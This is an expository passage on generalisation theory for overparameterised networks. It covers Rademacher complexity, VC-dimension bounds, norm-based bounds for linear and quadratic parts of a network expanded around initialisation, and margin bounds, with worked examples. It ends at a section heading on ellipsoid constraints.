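# Rademacher complexity bounds for the linear and quadratic parts of overparameterised networks

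## The generalisation gap, Rademacher complexity and parameter counting

Rademacher complexity measures how closely the functions in a set can match a random string of plus and minus signs. Learning theorists use it to bound the difference between a fitted function's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. Older bounds depend on the number of adjustable parameters instead. The two approaches give different results for neural networks, which often have many more weights than training examples and still predict new data well. In *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021) list questions that classical learning theory, which they consider too general, has trouble answering. The first is why networks with so many weights do not overfit.

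When a network's weights stay close to their starting values, its output is approximately the sum of a fixed function, a term linear in the change in the weights, and a term quadratic in that change. Norms can control the complexity of the linear and quadratic terms without counting parameters.

### Training error, test error and the function class

Supervised learning starts from $n$ examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, independent draws from one unknown distribution. Each input $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers and each $y_i$ is a label. A loss $\ell(f(x),y)$, here between 0 and 1, measures how wrong the prediction $f(x)$ is. The training error of a function $f$ is its average loss on the sample, and the test error is its expected loss on a new draw:

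$$\hat L(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad L(f)=\mathbb E\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

The generalisation gap is $L(f)-\hat L(f)$. The function class $F$ is the set of functions over which a bound must hold, for instance all linear functions of $x$ with weight norm at most $B$.

The gap is easy to bound if we choose $f$ before seeing the data, because the losses on the sample are then $n$ independent numbers with mean $L(f)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded variables, the gap is below $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $n=1000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this bound is 0.039.

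Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the training error of a learned function. As Ma (2022) points out in *Lecture Notes for Machine Learning Theory (CS229M/STATS214)*, the learned function depends on the whole training set, so its losses on that set are no longer independent. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, gives the extreme example of a classifier that stores the training set, returns $y_i$ at each stored $x_i$ and returns 17 everywhere else. Its training error is 0, but its test error is 1 if new inputs never coincide with stored ones.

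The usual remedy is to bound the gap for every function in the class at once, so that the bound holds for whichever function training picks. This is called uniform convergence. For a class of $k$ functions, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each with failure probability $\delta/k$ and summing these probabilities shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is below $\sqrt{\ln(k/\delta)/(2n)}$ for all of them. With a million functions and the same $n$ and $\delta$ as before, the bound rises from 0.039 to 0.092, a modest increase for such a large class. Telgarsky nevertheless calls the approach brute force, because it may control many functions that training would never reach.

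A class with real-valued weights is infinite, so $\ln k$ has to be replaced, for example by Rademacher complexity or a notion of dimension.

### Rademacher complexity, with a calculation by hand

Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ be independent fair coin flips with values $+1$ and $-1$. The empirical Rademacher complexity of $F$ on the sample $S=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ is

$$R_S(F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

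For each of the $2^n$ strings of signs, we find the highest correlation that any function in $F$ has with it. We then average these correlations over all the strings. Averaging the result over samples gives the expected complexity, $R_n(F)$.

Three points on a line, $x_1<x_2<x_3$, and two classes of functions are enough to illustrate this. The first class contains only the constant functions $+1$ and $-1$. The second contains the thresholds, which are $-1$ to the left of some cut and $+1$ to the right, so on the three points they produce the patterns $---$, $--+$, $-++$ and $+++$. The table lists the largest value of $\sum_i\sigma_i f(x_i)$ in each class for every string of signs.

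| Signs | Best sum, two constants | Best sum, thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| $+++$ | 3 | 3 |
| $---$ | 3 | 3 |
| $--+$ | 1 | 3 |
| $-++$ | 1 | 3 |
| $++-$ | 1 | 1 |
| $+--$ | 1 | 1 |
| $+-+$ | 1 | 1 |
| $-+-$ | 1 | 1 |
| Average, divided by 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

A class with a single function has complexity 0, since the random signs average out, and a class that can produce all eight sign patterns has complexity 1. As the sample size $n$ grows, the two constant functions match random signs less well, and the complexity of their class falls like $1/\sqrt n$. The class of all sign patterns has complexity 1 for every $n$.

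Rademacher complexity also depends on the scale of the functions. If the constant may take any value between $-B$ and $B$, the complexity on the three points is $B/2$. Changing $B$ can therefore make the complexity arbitrarily small or large, while the class still has one parameter.

Rademacher complexity depends on $F$ only through the vectors of outputs $(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$. Ma illustrates this with two ways of writing the linear functions, $\sum_i\theta_i x_i$ and $\sum_i\theta_i^3 w_i x_i$. The second has twice as many parameters but describes the same functions, so the complexity is the same. This property makes the measure attractive for overparameterised networks, which have more trainable parameters than training examples.

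### From random signs to a bound on the gap

Write $\ell\circ F$ for the class of losses, that is, the functions $(x,y)\mapsto\ell(f(x),y)$ with $f$ in $F$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

$$L(f)\ \le\ \hat L(f)+2R_S(\ell\circ F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Telgarsky states the theorem in this direction, while Ma bounds training error minus test error. The direction doesn't matter, because replacing every function by its negative leaves the complexity unchanged. At $\delta=0.05$ the last term is 0.129 for $n=1000$ and 0.018 for $n=50{,}000$, so with samples of the usual size the bound depends almost entirely on $R_S(\ell\circ F)$. If the loss ranges over an interval of length $c$ instead of 1, the last term is multiplied by $c$.

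The factor 2 comes from an argument called symmetrisation. Write $z_i$ for the pair $(x_i,y_i)$ and $\ell_f(z_i)$ for the loss of $f$ on it. Imagine a second sample $z_1',\dots,z_n'$ from the same distribution, a "ghost" sample that nobody ever collects. The test error of $f$ equals the expected average loss on the ghost sample. Moving that expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result, so

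$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{f}\big(L(f)-\hat L(f)\big)\ \le\ \mathbb E\,\sup_{f}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\ell_f(z_i')-\ell_f(z_i)\big).$$

Because $z_i$ and $z_i'$ have the same distribution, exchanging them flips the sign of the $i$-th term without changing the expectation. We can therefore multiply each term by a random sign $\sigma_i$. The supremum of the difference is at most the supremum over the ghost terms plus the supremum over the negated original terms. Each of these has expectation $R_n(\ell\circ F)$, so their sum has expectation $2R_n(\ell\circ F)$.

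This controls the gap on average over training sets, but in practice there is only one. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions of many independent variables, gives a bound for a single training set. Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most $1/n$, so the largest gap rarely exceeds its mean by more than $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. The difference between $R_S$ and $R_n$ rarely exceeds the same amount, and the bound counts this difference twice, which gives a total factor of 3 in front of the confidence term.

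The bound concerns the losses, while the functions themselves are usually easier to handle. The contraction rule connects them. Call a function $\phi$ of one variable $\kappa$-Lipschitz if $|\phi(s)-\phi(t)|\le\kappa|s-t|$ for all $s$ and $t$. If the loss is $\kappa$-Lipschitz in the prediction for every label, then

$$R_S(\ell\circ F)\le\kappa\,R_S(F).$$

Telgarsky proves this one example at a time. Averaging over $\sigma_1$ alone turns the supremum over one function into half of a supremum over two functions, $f$ and $g$, in which the first example contributes $\ell(f(x_1),y_1)-\ell(g(x_1),y_1)$. That difference is at most $\kappa|f(x_1)-g(x_1)|$. The other terms are symmetric in $f$ and $g$, so one can drop the absolute value. This gives the original expression with $\kappa f(x_1)$ in place of the first example's loss. Repeating the step for the other examples finishes the proof.

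The logistic loss is 1-Lipschitz. The squared loss $(f(x)-y)^2$ is Lipschitz only on a bounded range, with constant $4M$ if predictions and labels lie between $-M$ and $M$. The 0–1 loss, which is 1 when the prediction has the wrong sign and 0 when it has the right one, is discontinuous in a real-valued prediction, so it has no Lipschitz constant. A common substitute is the ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 to 0 as $yf(x)$ rises from 0 to a chosen margin $\gamma$. It is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, and its Lipschitz constant is $1/\gamma$. If the functions take only the values $\pm1$, no substitute is necessary, because Ma shows that the 0–1 loss class then has exactly half the complexity of $F$, which gives 1/3 for the thresholds above.

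The theorem requires a class that does not depend on the data, so one cannot train a network, measure how far its weights have moved and then apply the theorem to the ball of exactly that radius. Ma handles the same problem for margins with a grid, which also works for norms. One can fix $K$ radii in advance, such as successive powers of two, apply the theorem to each with failure probability $\delta/K$, and then use the smallest ball that contains the trained weights. This replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2K/\delta)$ and increases the radius by at most a factor of two. With 20 radii and 50,000 examples, the confidence term rises from 0.018 to 0.025.

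### Counting parameters instead

The older approach assigns a dimension to each class of classifiers. A class shatters a set of points if its classifiers can label the points in every possible way. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The thresholds above have VC dimension 1, because no threshold labels the left of two points $+$ and the right one $-$.

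Affine classifiers on $\mathbb{R}^d$, which return the sign of $a^\top x-b$, have VC dimension $d+1$. They shatter the set consisting of the origin and the $d$ coordinate unit vectors. They cannot shatter any set of $d+2$ points, because by Radon's lemma any such set can be split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect, and no hyperplane separates them.

Classifiers of the form $\operatorname{sign}(x^\top Ax)$, where $A$ is a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix, have VC dimension $D=d(d+1)/2$, the number of free entries of $A$. The form $x^\top Ax$ is linear in the $D$ products $x_ix_j$ with $i\le j$. These products are linearly independent as functions, so there are $D$ points at which a suitable $A$ produces any values, and hence any signs. For any $D+1$ points $z_1,\dots,z_{D+1}$, the possible vectors of values lie in a subspace of dimension at most $D$, so some nonzero vector $c$ satisfies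 $\sum_k c_k\,z_k^\top Az_k=0$ for every $A$. Replacing $c$ by $-c$ if necessary, we can assume that $c$ has a positive entry. A form that is positive exactly at the points with $c_k>0$ would make this sum positive, so no $A$ produces that sign pattern. Adding a linear term and a constant raises the VC dimension to $(d+1)(d+2)/2$.

A ReLU network, which applies $\max(0,z)$ in its hidden units, has VC dimension roughly $pL$ if it has $p$ parameters and $L$ layers. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved an upper bound of order $pL\log p$ and a lower bound of order $pL\log(p/L)$ in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*. For the upper bound, they divide the space of weights into cells within which every hidden unit stays either on or off at each sample point. Inside a cell the output is a polynomial in the weights, and classical results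 limit how many sign patterns polynomials can produce. Telgarsky remarks that the lower bound holds for a specially built architecture for each $p$ and $L$, not for every network of that size.

The pseudo-dimension extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions, as regression requires. It is the largest number of points $x_i$ for which one can choose levels $t_i$ so that functions in the class pass above and below those levels in every combination. For linear functions and quadratic forms, it equals the number of free coefficients, by the argument just given. For networks, *A general approximation lower bound in $L^p$ norm* (2022) recalls the well-known result that the pseudo-dimension is at most the VC dimension of a network of the same depth with one more input and one more weight.

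These dimensions feed into the same theorem as before. A class of VC dimension $V$ can label $n$ points in at most $(n+1)^V$ ways, by the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of a class with $N$ sign patterns by $\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$. Together they give

$$R_S(F)\le\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(n+1)}{n}}.$$

For the thresholds on three points, this bound is 0.96, while the exact value is 0.67. A finer argument removes the logarithm and gives a bound of a constant times $\sqrt{V/n}$.

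### Why the square root of p/n is vacuous for large networks

The error cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. With $n=50{,}000$, the displayed bound is vacuous once $V$ exceeds about 2,300. The version without the logarithm remains informative for larger $V$, but it too is vacuous by the time $V$ is a moderate multiple of $n$.

The next table gives orders of magnitude for inputs with 784 coordinates, the size of a 28-by-28-pixel image. The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 units and a single output. It has $1000\cdot785+1001=786{,}001$ parameters by Berner and colleagues' formula for fully connected networks. The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

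| Class | Dimension | Examples needed for $\sqrt{V/n}=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Affine classifiers | 785 | 78,500 |
| Quadratic forms | 307,720 | about 31 million |
| Two-layer ReLU network, 1,000 units | about 1.6 million ($pL$) | about 157 million |

Even without the factor for depth, 60,000 training examples give this network $\sqrt{p/n}\approx3.6$, and widening the hidden layer tenfold raises the figure to 11.4.

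Better constants cannot make such bounds useful. Suppose a class shatters some set of $2n$ points, and let the data distribution be uniform on that set. A sample of size $n$ includes at most half of the points. Since the class can produce every labelling, it contains a function that is right on all the sampled points and wrong on all the others. Its training error is 0 and its test error is at least 1/2. If the class shatters $kn$ points, the test error of the worst such function is at least $1-1/k$. Any uniform bound on the generalisation gap that depends on the class only through its VC dimension must be at least this large. The dimension alone cannot rule out that training finds such a function or that real data resemble a shattered set, though the example does not show that either happens.

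The $\sqrt{p/n}$ bound barely depends on the size of the weights, and its derivation in Ma's notes shows why. A finite net of spacing $\varepsilon$ with at most $(3B/\varepsilon)^p$ points covers the ball of weight vectors in $\mathbb R^p$ with norm at most $B$. The finite-class bound, applied to this net, depends on the logarithm of its size, $p\ln(3B/\varepsilon)$. Because $B$ appears only inside the logarithm, shrinking it a thousandfold barely changes the bound, although it shrinks the outputs of a linear function a thousandfold. The Rademacher complexity of linear functions with weight norm at most $B$ on inputs of norm at most $C$ is at most $BC/\sqrt n$, which is proportional to $B$ and does not depend on the dimension $d$.

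Telgarsky traces the idea that norms can matter more than parameter counts to 1996 work by Peter Bartlett, which showed cases where generalisation varies with the norms while the architecture and its VC dimension stay fixed. Textbooks have moved in the same direction. For example, *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) includes a section on Rademacher complexity in its classification chapter and leaves VC dimension largely to other books.

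### Expanding a two-layer network around its starting weights

Replacing parameter counting with Rademacher complexity is not enough to give a useful bound. If a wide network with unrestricted weights can fit any labels on the sample, the Rademacher complexity of its classifiers is 1, the largest possible value, and the bound is still vacuous. The class has to be smaller, and one natural way to restrict it is to limit the distance from initialisation, which is the norm of the difference between the trained and starting weights.

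Consider a network with $m$ hidden units,

$$f(x;W)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\varphi(w_j^\top x),$$

in which training changes the hidden weights $w_j$ and leaves the output weights $a_j$ alone, so that $p=md$. Let $w_j^0$ be the starting weights, $u_j=w_j-w_j^0$ the change, and $W_0$ and $U$ the matrices with these rows. If the activation function $\varphi$ is smooth, a Taylor expansion of each unit gives

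$$f(x;W_0+U)=\underbrace{\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_j\varphi(w_j^{0\top}x)}_{\text{constant part}}+\underbrace{\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_j\varphi'(w_j^{0\top}x)\,u_j^\top x}_{\text{linear part}}+\underbrace{\frac1{2\sqrt m}\sum_j a_j\varphi''(w_j^{0\top}x)\,(u_j^\top x)^2}_{\text{quadratic part}}+\cdots$$

The dots stand for terms of third and higher order in $U$. "Linear" and "quadratic" refer to the change in the weights, and both parts can depend on $x$ in complicated ways through $\varphi'$ and $\varphi''$. The formula does not apply directly to ReLU because its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. If training also changes the output weights by $b_j$, the linear part gains the term $\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_j b_j\varphi(w_j^{0\top}x)$ and the quadratic part gains $\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_j b_j\varphi'(w_j^{0\top}x)\,u_j^\top x$.

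Studying the parts separately pays because of how Rademacher complexity treats sums. Adding one fixed function to every member of a class leaves the complexity unchanged, since the random signs average it away. The constant part therefore costs nothing, provided the starting weights do not depend on the training data. For the other two, the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so

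$$R_S(\text{linear}+\text{quadratic})\le R_S(\text{linear})+R_S(\text{quadratic}).$$

The width and how far the weights move determine which of the two terms is larger. The linear part is linear in the $p$ entries of $U$, and the quadratic part is linear in the $p(p+1)/2$ products of pairs of those entries. A parameter-counting bound grows with the number of these coordinates, whereas a norm bound grows only with the size of $U$ or of the matrix of products.

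## Linear functions with a bounded norm

The linear part of a network is a linear function of the weight change, so the natural place to start is the class of linear functions whose weight vector has Euclidean norm at most $B$:

$$F_B=\{x\mapsto w^\top x:\ \|w\|\le B\}.$$

The proof that its complexity is at most $BC/\sqrt n$ for inputs of norm at most $C$ is short enough to give in full.

### The bound for the Euclidean ball

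Fix the sample and one string of signs, and let $v=\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$ be the signed sum of the inputs. Since the functions are linear, $\sum_i\sigma_i w^\top x_i=w^\top v$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $w^\top v\le\|w\|\,\|v\|\le B\|v\|$, with equality when $w$ has length $B$ and points along $v$. The supremum is therefore exactly $B\|v\|$, and

$$R_S(F_B)=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\|.$$

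The mean of a length is awkward to compute, but the mean of its square is not. By Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb E\|v\|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E\|v\|^2}$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb E\|v\|^2=\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\mathbb E[\sigma_i\sigma_k]\,x_i^\top x_k=\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2.$$

The cross terms vanish because two independent signs have a product that averages to 0, while $\sigma_i^2=1$ always. Hence

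$$R_S(F_B)\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{BC}{\sqrt n}.$$

The argument does not involve the dimension $d$, and because it uses only inner products, it also holds for feature vectors with infinitely many coordinates. Multiplying the inputs by random signs turns them into the steps of a random walk. After $n$ steps of length at most $C$, the walk is typically within about $C\sqrt n$ of its start, whereas steps that all pointed the same way could take it as far as $Cn$.

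The middle expression can be much smaller than $BC/\sqrt n$ when a few inputs have much larger norms than the rest. If 100 of 10,000 inputs have norm 10 and the others have norm 1, the middle expression is $0.014B$, whereas $BC/\sqrt n$ with $C=10$ is $0.1B$.

Moving the centre of the ball from zero to some $w_0$ adds the fixed function $w_0^\top x$ to every member of the class, which leaves the complexity unchanged. Distance from initialisation can therefore replace the norm, but it also follows that a small complexity is no evidence that the class suits the data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with functions on the integers modulo 19. Adding the cubic $x^3-4x^2$ to each of the 361 straight lines $a_1x+a_0$ gives another class of 361 functions. Overfitting is equally limited in both classes because they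 are the same size, but each fits most samples from the other badly. A norm limit controls the gap between training and test error, but whether the training error is low depends on where the ball is centred.

### A lower bound of the same size

Jensen's inequality is the only step that loses anything after the second inequality's $C$ is set aside, and it loses little. Khintchine's inequality states that, for any numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$,

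$$\mathbb E\Big|\sum_i\sigma_ia_i\Big|\ \ge\ \frac1{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_ia_i^2}.$$

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, apply it to each coordinate $v_j=\sum_i\sigma_ix_{ij}$ of the signed sum. Because a norm is convex, the average length of $v$ is at least the length of the vector with entries $\mathbb E|v_j|$. Therefore

$$\mathbb E\|v\|\ \ge\ \sqrt{\sum_j(\mathbb E|v_j|)^2}\ \ge\ \frac1{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2},$$

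and the complexity of $F_B$ lies between 71% and 100% of the upper bound on every sample.

Simple samples reach both ends of this range. If the inputs are orthogonal, the cross terms are zero for every choice of signs and the upper bound is exact. With two identical inputs $x$, the signed sum has length $2\|x\|$ or 0 with equal probability, so its mean length is $\|x\|$, compared with $\sqrt2\,\|x\|$ in the upper bound.

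The rate $1/\sqrt n$ is also the actual rate for the averages that the theory is meant to control. Suppose the distribution of the inputs is symmetric about the origin, so that $x_i$ and $\sigma_ix_i$ have the same distribution. The largest difference between the true mean and the sample mean of $w^\top x$ over the ball is then $B\|\frac1n\sum_ix_i\|$, and its expectation is exactly the expected complexity $R_n(F_B)$. A bound on the loss can still be better, as shown below for large margins.

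### Other norms, and the logarithm of the dimension

For any norm on the weights, the dual norm $\|v\|_*$ is the largest value of $w^\top v$ over all $w$ with $\|w\|\le1$. The first step of the derivation then works as before and gives

$$R_S=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\Big\|_*.$$

The $\ell_p$ norm is $\|w\|_p=(\sum_j|w_j|^p)^{1/p}$, and its dual is the $\ell_{p^*}$ norm with $1/p+1/p^*=1$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of absolute values, and its dual is the largest absolute value of any coordinate.

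Under an $\ell_1$ limit, $w^\top v$ is largest at a corner of the allowed set, where all the weight $B$ sits on one coordinate with one sign. There are only $2d$ corners, so the class behaves like a finite one. Massart's lemma, in its general form, bounds the expected maximum of $\sum_i\sigma_ia_i$ over $N$ vectors $a$ of length at most $r$ by $r\sqrt{2\ln N}$. With $N=2d$ this yields

$$R_S\le\frac Bn\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}\ \max_j\sqrt{\sum_ix_{ij}^2}\ \le\ BC_\infty\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}},$$

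where $C_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any input coordinate. Going from a million coordinates to a million million raises the factor $\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$ only from 5.4 to 7.5. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved this bound and the Euclidean one in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step mechanically, along with the theorem that turns complexity into a bound on the gap.

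The logarithm is necessary. Awasthi and colleagues take $d=2^n$ and let the coordinates run through all possible sign patterns on the $n$ examples. One coordinate always matches the random signs perfectly, so the complexity is $B$, while the upper bound is about $1.18B$ for large $n$. They concede that such a dimension is unrealistic for most applications, since 20 examples already require about a million coordinates.

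For other values of $p$, their result uses the size of each coordinate across the sample, $s_j=\sqrt{\sum_ix_{ij}^2}$. With $s=(s_1,\dots,s_d)$ and any $p>1$,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\frac Bn\|s\|_{p^*}\ \le\ R_S\ \le\ c_p\,\frac Bn\|s\|_{p^*},$$

where $c_p=1$ for $p\ge2$ and

$$c_p=\sqrt2\left[\frac{\Gamma\big(\frac{p^*+1}2\big)}{\sqrt\pi}\right]^{1/p^*}\quad\text{for }1<p\le2.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. In the second range, $c_p$ lies between $\sqrt{p^*/e}$ and $\sqrt{(p^*+1)/e}$. The proof of the upper bound follows the Euclidean proof, but uses the power $p^*$ in Jensen's inequality and applies the upper bound from Khintchine's inequality to each coordinate.

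As $p$ approaches 1, $p^*$ and $c_p$ both tend to infinity. The constant $c_p$ must diverge because a finite limit would give an $\ell_1$ bound independent of $d$. These bounds still give an $\ell_1$ bound, because the $\ell_1$ ball lies inside every $\ell_p$ ball of the same radius. Taking $p^*=2\ln d$ gives the factor $\sqrt{2\ln d+1}$, slightly smaller than Massart's $\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$.

*On the Complexity of Linear Prediction* (Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, 2008) gave the earlier bound for $1<p\le2$. It has the constant $\sqrt{p^*-1}$ and takes the $\ell_{p^*}$ norm of each example before combining the examples, whereas the bound of Awasthi and colleagues first takes the norm of each coordinate across the examples. The two bounds agree at $p=2$, and the newer one is never larger. It can be much smaller for sparse inputs. Suppose $n=d=10{,}000$, each input is a different coordinate unit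 vector, $B=1$ and $p=4/3$. The signed sum then has 10,000 entries of $\pm1$ whatever the signs, so the complexity is exactly 0.001. The newer bound gives 0.0013 and the older one 0.017.

The older method is more general, however. Cross terms cancel only in a norm that comes from an inner product, and Kakade and colleagues replace that step with strong convexity. Take a function $F$ of the weights with minimum 0 that curves upward at least as fast as $\frac\sigma2\|w\|^2$, where $\sigma$ is now a constant and not a sign. Let the class contain all $w$ with $F(w)\le B^2$, and let $C$ bound the dual norm of the inputs. For any $\lambda>0$, convex duality splits the correlation with the random signs into a part that depends on the weights, at most $B^2/\lambda$, and a part that depends on the signed sum, at most $\lambda C^2/(2\sigma n)$ on average. The best $\lambda$ gives

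$$R_n\le BC\sqrt{\frac{2}{\sigma n}}.$$

With $F(w)=\|w\|^2$ and $\sigma=2$, this is $BC/\sqrt n$ again.

The same theorem, applied to entropy, explains the $\ln d$ in the $\ell_1$ bound. For non-negative weights $w$ that sum to $B$, the complexity is at most $BC_\infty\sqrt{2E/n}$, where $E$ is an upper bound on the relative entropy between $w/B$ and the uniform distribution over coordinates. Weight spread evenly over half of the coordinates has a relative entropy of only $\ln 2$. Weight concentrated on a single coordinate has a relative entropy of $\ln d$, and the $\ell_1$ bound contains this logarithm because it allows such weights.

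### A million dimensions

Let $d=1{,}000{,}000$, $n=10{,}000$ and $B=10$, and let the inputs have norm at most 1. The Euclidean bound is $B/\sqrt{n}=10/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.1$. The parameter-counting bound is $\sqrt{d/n}=10$, which is 100 times larger and vacuous.

Now keep $d$, $n$ and $B$, but give the inputs independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, for example fair coin flips with values $\pm1$. Each input then has norm 1,000, and the same formula gives

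$$\frac{BC}{\sqrt n}=\frac{10\cdot1000}{100}=100=B\sqrt{d/n}.$$

The bound again depends on dimension, through $C$, and so does the complexity itself. Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, calculated the complexity for inputs with independent coordinates, as $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, and obtained $B\sqrt{d/n}$ exactly. For Gaussian inputs, they also proved that the classifiers $\operatorname{sign}(w^\top x)$ have complexity of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. This is the same rate as the VC bound, so a bound based on counting parameters is not much looser than necessary on such data.

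Whether the Euclidean bound is dimension-free depends on what stays fixed as $d$ grows. Rebeschini (2022), in *Rademacher Complexity. Examples*, fixes the largest coordinate, uses $\|x\|\le\sqrt d\,\|x\|_\infty$, and describes the complexity of the same class as growing with $\sqrt d$.

Dividing the inputs by 1,000 would bring their norm back to 1 and the bound back to 0.1, but it would shrink the outputs by the same factor. With coordinates of variance 1, $w^\top x$ has standard deviation $\|w\|$, which is at most 10. After the division, it is at most 0.01. In both cases the complexity is ten times the typical output, and this ratio equals $\sqrt{d/n}$.

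The norm bound helps when inputs have larger components along some directions than others. If inputs of norm 1 have a component of about 0.1 along the direction that determines the label, a weight vector of norm 10 in that direction produces outputs of about 1, while the complexity stays at most 0.1. If the inputs are spread evenly over a million directions, the typical component is 0.001, and the same weight vector produces outputs of about 0.01.

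An $\ell_1$ limit helps instead when the inputs are spread evenly but the target depends on few coordinates. For the same $\pm1$ inputs, a target that gives equal weight to $k$ coordinates, scaled so that its output has standard deviation 1, has $\|w\|_2=1$ and $\|w\|_1=\sqrt k$. The table gives the complexity bound for the smallest ball of each kind that contains the target.

| Coordinates used, $k$ | $\lVert w\rVert_1$ | $\ell_1$ bound | Euclidean bound |
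|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.17 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.54 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 54 | 10 |

The $\ell_1$ bound is the smaller of the two if the target depends on no more than about 34,000 coordinates, but it is small enough to be useful only if the target depends on a few dozen at most.

### Reading the norm against the margin

In classification, the value of $B$ means nothing by itself. The prediction $\operatorname{sign}(w^\top x)$ stays the same if we halve $w$, while the complexity of the ball that contains $w$ falls by half. The margin $\gamma$ sets the scale. For the ramp loss, the contraction rule gives the bound that Bandeira and colleagues prove in their textbook. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $w$ with $\|w\|\le B$ satisfies

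$$\Pr\big(y\,w^\top x\le0\big)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Phi_\gamma(y_iw^\top x_i)+\frac{2BC}{\gamma\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\Phi_\gamma$ is the ramp loss as a function of $y\,w^\top x$. Only the ratio $BC/\gamma$ matters. Doubling the weights, the inputs or both changes nothing if the margin grows by the same factor.

In the example with inputs of norm at most 1, suppose that $y_iw^\top x_i\ge1$ for every training example. Then the average ramp loss is zero at $\gamma=1$. The complexity term is 0.2 and the confidence term at $\delta=0.05$ is 0.041, so the test error is at most 0.24. A hard-margin support vector machine finds the shortest $w$ that satisfies this condition on all the training data. Because the length of that $w$ depends on the data, we have to choose $B$ from a grid fixed in advance.

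Alternatively, one can fix $B$ and let the margin $\gamma$ vary. A version of the bound by Kakade and colleagues holds for all $\gamma>0$ at once. It uses the fraction of training examples with margin below $\gamma$, doubles the complexity term to $4BC/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, and adds a term that depends on $BC/\gamma$ only through an iterated logarithm. In the example, this extra term is 0.013 and the whole bound is 0.43. Nearly all of the increase comes from doubling the complexity term.

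For large margins, a sharper analysis can improve on the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) determines, up to a constant factor, how the best possible guarantee depends on the margin, the sample size and the share of training examples inside the margin. After the weights and inputs are rescaled to norm at most 1, the margin is $g=\gamma/(BC)$. If a fixed share of the examples lies inside the margin, the Rademacher term $1/(g\sqrt n)$ already has the best possible order. If none does, the term improves to $\ln(e\,g^2n)/(g^2n)$. For $g=0.1$ and a million examples, this lowers the term from 0.01 to 0.001, ignoring constants. With 10,000 examples, it lowers the term only from 0.1 to 0.056, and the unspecified constant could cancel that improvement.

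The margin also determines whether the bound can distinguish real labels from random ones. For given labels, the largest average of $y_iw^\top x_i$ over the ball is $\frac Bn\|\sum_iy_ix_i\|$, and the smallest margin on the sample cannot exceed this maximum. If the labels are coin flips, the expected value of this maximum is the Rademacher complexity, which is at most $BC/\sqrt n$. At $\gamma=BC/\sqrt n$, the complexity term $2BC/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ equals 2 and the bound is vacuous, as it should be because random labels cannot be predicted.

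With orthogonal inputs of norm $C$, the largest achievable margin is $BC/\sqrt n$ for every labelling. A linear classifier can therefore fit any labels, and it needs the same norm for real labels as for random ones. With 10,000 orthogonal inputs of norm 1, a margin of 1 requires $\|w\|=100$. A norm of 10 is enough for real labels only if the vectors $y_ix_i$ point largely in a common direction, so that their sum is much longer than it would be with random labels.

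## Norm limits that differ from one direction to another

A ball allows the same weight in every direction. Inputs usually vary far more along some directions than along others, however, and a target may need large weights along only a few of them. An ellipsoid can reflect both facts. For a symmetric, positive definite $d\times d$ matrix $A$, let

$$F_A=\{x\mapsto w^\top x:\ w^\top Aw\le1\}.$$

The axes of the ellipsoid point along the eigenvectors of $A$, and weights can extend up to $b$ along an axis with eigenvalue $1/b^2$. The ball of radius $B$ is the case $A=I/B^2$.

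### The bound for an ellipsoid

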